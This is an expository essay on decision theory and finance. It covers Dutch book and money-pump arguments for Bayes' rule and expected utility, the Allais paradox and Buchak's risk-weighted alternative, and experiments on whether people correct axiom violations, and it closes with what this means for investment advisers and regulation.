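Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book. David Lewis devised one against people who plan to depart from Bayes' rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the bets in general form, and they apply easily to the firm in the first section. An investor thinks that the firm is equally likely to be good or bad, that the news is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 70% of firms with good news are good. But the investor plans to ignore the news and stay at 0.5. Before the news comes out, a trader sells the investor two bets:

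- For 70, a bet that pays 100 if the firm is good. If the news is bad, the trader cancels this bet and returns the 70.
- For 10, a bet that pays 20 if the news is good.

The investor considers both prices fair. If the news is bad, the investor gets the 70 back and loses 10 on the second bet. If the news is good, the investor makes 10 on the second bet. But the investor still puts the probability that the firm is good at 0.5, so now values the first bet at only 50 and sells it back to the trader at that price, losing 20. Either way, the investor loses 10 overall. The trader would take the other side of each bet against an investor who planned to overreact.

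The trader needs to know the plan in advance. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that if the investor has no plan, the trader cannot tell which side to take. An investor who jumped to 0.9 on good news would value the first bet at 90 and make a profit. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* agrees that people who choose their new belief only after hearing the news are not vulnerable to a Dutch book, however they choose it. This matters for finance because few investors state in advance how they will revise their beliefs after an earnings report. A trader could still expect to profit by studying their habits, but only by learning more about those habits than the investors themselves know.

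The argument also assumes that people accept any bet whose average payoff seems fair to them. An investor who weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains values the second bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 22.5 = −6.25 and refuses it. The trader can't exploit this investor, however badly the investor updates. The standard argument that rational investors update their beliefs correctly therefore relies on something close to the assumption that they maximise expected utility.

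Frank Ramsey, who introduced Dutch books in 1926, gave a reply that does not depend on anyone losing money. He thought it absurd for a person's choice to depend on how the options are offered. The investor in the example is inconsistent even if no trader ever appears, because the investor pays 70 for a bet that counts only if the news is good, while planning to value the same bet at 50 in that case.

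Another problem is that similar betting arguments seem to imply that reasonable people are irrational. William Talbott imagined a woman who ate spaghetti last night and is almost certain of it. She eats spaghetti one day in ten, and expects that in a year she will have forgotten this dinner and will put the probability that she ate spaghetti that night at 0.1. A bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against her unless she lets that future opinion guide her now, which would be silly. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* considers whether to reject all arguments of this kind, and criticises one proposed test for separating the good ones from the bad.

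A simpler defence of Bayes' rule uses accuracy. The investor's own beliefs imply that 70% of firms with good news are good. A forecast of 0.7 for such firms has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. This argument doesn't depend on betting or on the investor's attitude to risk. Ignoring news that one considers informative is therefore a mistake for anyone who wants accurate beliefs. An investor who thinks the news is uninformative does not make this mistake, and neither does one who is still learning how the economy works.

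### A fee for changing one's mind

The corresponding argument for expected utility is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person paying for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022) constructs several in *Money-Pump Arguments*. One works against the Allais chooser described earlier, who prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

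Suppose this person owns a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where it gives an 80% chance of 4,000. Before the first stage, a trader offers to lock the ticket for a fee of 10, so that the owner cannot exchange it later. If the owner refuses and the ticket reaches the second stage, the trader will offer a guaranteed 3,000 for it.

The owner foresees accepting the later offer, so refusing to lock the ticket amounts to holding a 25% chance of 3,000. The owner prefers a 20% chance of 4,000, even after a small fee, and so pays the 10 to lock the ticket. Refusing both offers would have kept the same ticket without the fee, so the owner is 10 poorer whatever happens.

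One reply is that the owner should plan to refuse both offers and keep to the plan, a policy that Edward McClennen defended and called resolute choice. Gustafsson considers six versions and rejects them all. If the owner refuses the 3,000 while still preferring it, they act against their own preference at the moment of choice. If they come to prefer the gamble because they planned to take it, they have given up the preferences they were trying to defend. If they bind themselves in advance, they are using an option that was not in the original problem, and a trader could charge for it.

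Mark Machina proposed another defence in 1989, in which risks that a person has already faced still count. In his example, a mother with one treat and two children tosses a coin to decide who gets it. If her daughter wins, the mother does not want to toss again, although before the toss she preferred tossing to giving the treat to either child outright. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat awarded by a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat simply handed over. This seems right about the mother, but it is harder to say what similar concern the owner of a lottery ticket would have.

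The objection to resolute choice is less convincing in practice than in theory. Investors can often bind themselves cheaply, for example with an automatic order to sell, and Heimer and colleagues found that more people accepted a risk when they could commit to their plan. Most people would not pay the 10 anyway. In Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage experiment, most chose the 3,000 in advance, so they would have turned down the lock and later taken the 3,000. Ramsey's complaint still applies to them, because most people preferred the 4,000 when the same overall odds came in a single stage.

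### Savage's second thoughts

Allais put his own version of the problem to Savage in Paris in 1952. It is easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. (The dollar amounts are Gustafsson's. Allais used francs.)

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | 0 | $5 million | $1 million |
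| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 0 | $5 million | 0 |

Like many people, Savage took the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second, which violated his own theory. He then listed the payoffs ticket by ticket and saw that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options in each choice. Only the first eleven tickets matter, and the two choices are identical on those. Savage decided that he preferred the certain million on those eleven tickets, switched to the safe option in the second choice, and said he had corrected an error.

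Allais drew the opposite conclusion. According to *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018), he offered the problem as an argument about "the rational man" rather than the "real man", and cared less about whether a choice was rational than about whether the person making it was. On this view, if sensible people who understand probability make these choices, the axiom is at fault. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) defends Savage's reasoning as a way for him to change his own mind, but denies that it supports behavioural economists who claim to know what other people would prefer if they made no errors.

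Savage's argument assumes that one can judge each group of tickets separately. The philosopher Lara Buchak rejected this in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. She argues that a rational person may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as about their average utility. In her theory, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility, one ranks the outcomes from worst, $x_1$, to best, $x_n$, and computes

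$$u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least }x_i)\big)\,\big[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big].$$

The person starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of getting at least that much. If $r(p)=p$, this is expected utility. A cautious person might have $r(p)=p^2$. Suppose the utility of nothing is 0, of $1 million is 1 and of $5 million is 2. In the first choice, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.10² ≈ 0.990. In the second, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² ≈ 0.012 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.020. The person therefore takes the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second, as Allais described. The risk of drawing ticket 1 lowers the value of the million by 0.020 when the million is otherwise certain, but by only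 0.002 when it is already unlikely.

Gustafsson answers with another money pump. Suppose a coin toss will give the person either the risky option from the first choice or the safe option from the second, which are the two they like less. Once they know which they have, they will pay $2,000 to exchange it for the one they prefer. But before the toss, the overall chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, with or without the exchanges. Foreseeing that they will spend $2,000 for no benefit, the person pays $1,000 now to prevent the exchange, although they could have declined it later. The argument is hard for Buchak to dismiss, because the only rule it uses for comparing gambles is weaker than one she accepts. A defender has to return to resolute choice, so the dispute is about whether a rational person can keep to a plan they no longer like.

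Even if Buchak is right, her theory justifies only some departures from SEU. It has no reference point, so it does not justify reacting differently to the same final amounts of money when the experimenter calls them gains or losses. It also requires people to prefer the gamble that offers better chances of reaching every amount. It therefore does not justify the narrow framing that led most people, in Tversky and Kahneman's paired choices, to pick a combination that was $10 worse than another whatever happened.

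### When the evidence does not settle a probability

In a 2012 article, *Rationality of Belief*, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler made a different criticism of the theory, arguing that Savage's axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. The axioms are not sufficient because they require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. An investor who is certain that shares rise whenever the moon is full, and trades accordingly, can satisfy every axiom. Most people would call this investor irrational because no evidence supports the belief, but the axioms do not require beliefs to be based on evidence.

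They argue that the axioms are not necessary, because evidence is sometimes too thin to justify any particular probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times has grounds for saying the probability of heads is 0.5, but someone asked about an unprecedented war has no such grounds, and may be more reasonable in admitting this than in picking a number to satisfy the axioms. If so, some ambiguity-averse investors are not making a mistake.

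Schweighofer-Kodritsch disagrees, saying that SEU concerns what to do rather than what to assert, and that someone who must choose between betting on an election and betting on a coin toss will reveal something about their probability whether or not they feel able to state one. If they accept independence for gambles with known odds, he thinks they should want to choose as though they had probabilities for everything else. This is a good reply to someone who accepts independence, but it gives an Allais chooser no reason to accept it. Savage was less strict about unknown odds than about the Allais problem. In letters he admitted to "vagueness" about the likelihood of total war, and seemed willing to consider a theory that allowed for such vagueness.

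### Whether people correct themselves

Gilboa has proposed calling behaviour irrational for a person if they would want to change it, or feel embarrassed by it, after someone explained it to them. By this test, Savage's first answer was irrational for Savage, but the same answer might not be irrational for someone else.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices involving imaginary money, and most of those who violated the sure-thing principle kept doing so after reading an argument for it. Humphrey and Kruse later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Participants who had violated the principle read Savage's argument, those who had obeyed it read Allais's, and everyone then chose again. The overall violation rate was about 41% both before and after, although 32 people switched to obeying the principle and 33 switched to violating it. Before reading the arguments,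 people had violated it in both directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. Many people evidently had no firm view until they read an argument, and each argument convinced some of them.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a result closer to Savage's in 2022. They let students at Ohio State University choose general rules to make decisions for them. Some 83% chose independence, but 75% of those students then violated it in their own choices. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% dropped the rule, and almost half left the conflict as it was. For transitivity, only 17% did so. That rule says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

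Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms, because it presented them beside nonsensical rules, which made them look better, and let people revise only when they had endorsed an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues removed the nonsensical rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and asked all 237 participants in their main experiment at the University of Bonn to review all the relevant choices. They also displayed the gambles so that people could see what each would pay in the same event.

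Support for the axioms was much lower. Only 40% wanted their choices made for them according to a version of the sure-thing principle. Participants who endorsed an axiom were no less likely to break it than those who did not. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and ended up rejecting it. A quarter of all cases fitted one of these definitions, and about 70% of those were intentional. Of the roughly half of participants who could be classified overall, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% did so intentionally.

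These figures probably overstate how many people have a considered objection to the axioms. Leaving a choice unchanged takes no effort, and someone who did not understand the axiom would also keep violating it. People who corrected their choices without endorsing the axiom counted as neither mistaken nor intentional. The results for dominance, the rule that one should take a gamble with better chances of reaching every amount, are particularly hard to interpret as considered objections. In one problem, both gambles offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first also offered a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance. Choosing the second might spare a person some regret, because it sometimes pays €30 when the first pays nothing. But the first gamble pays more than the second 62% of the time. About half of the clear violations of dominance were intentional by the researchers' definition,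 so persistence does not prove that a choice is sensible.

People also correct themselves without hearing any argument when the choice is described more clearly. Schweighofer-Kodritsch describes an experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa in which participants chose between bets on Ellsberg's three-colour urn. When the description made clear that a yellow ball would win under either bet, violations of SEU fell from about 58% to about 28%. About half the violations therefore seem to come from overlooking what the bets have in common. The rest may reflect a real dislike of unknown odds.

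### What this means for investors and their advisers

Whether a choice is a mistake affects what an adviser or regulator should do about it. The share described earlier costs 3 and has a 1% chance of paying 100, so buyers lose 2 on average. A buyer who thinks the chance is 3% has made a belief error, and telling them the true odds should end the purchases. Another buyer knows the odds, has thought about the average loss, and still wants the small chance of a large gain. An adviser can check that this buyer can afford the loss, but is no better placed than the buyer to judge what the buyer should want.

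A buyer with high cognitive uncertainty falls between these two. They know the chance is 1% but cannot work out what such a gamble is worth to them, and settle on 3 as a compromise. Repeating the odds would not help, but it might help to say that a thousand such shares would cost 3,000 and pay back about 1,000. Barberis concludes that if probability weighting reflects the limits of the brain rather than a true preference, buying lottery-like assets is "more of a mistake than previously thought". How much more is uncertain, since the participants who best understood Oprea's experiment still showed the usual patterns when the risk was real.

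Information also corrects belief errors less reliably than it might seem to. An investor who gives news too little weight will probably give an adviser's evidence too little weight. It may be better to state the conclusion, for example that 97 out of 100 such draws come from the mostly blue urn, than to supply more evidence and leave the updating to the investor. A quasi-Bayesian has to accept that another model is possible before information can correct the error.

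Conversely, information can help people who have made no error. The maxmin investor in an earlier section put the probability that the firm was good between 0.5 and 0.8, and refused to buy. If further research raised the lower limit to 0.6, the worst-case expected value would be 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 24 = 2.4, and the investor would buy. Information doesn't help the loss-averse investor who already believes the correct probability of 0.7. An adviser who wrongly assumes this investor missed the news will explain it again, to no effect. It would be more useful to ask whether the investor wants to judge the share alone or together with everything else they own.

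Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without restricting them, often say that nudges only help people avoid what those people would themselves call mistakes. Experiments on departures from SEU support this claim for some people and contradict it for others, and an adviser cannot tell from a purchase which kind of person made it. This favours measures that let investors decide for themselves whether to change their behaviour, such as a plain statement of the average loss or the option to set a selling rule in advance. A ban on selling lottery-like shares to private investors would protect buyers who misjudge the odds or are confused, but it would also stop buyers who understand the gamble and want it.
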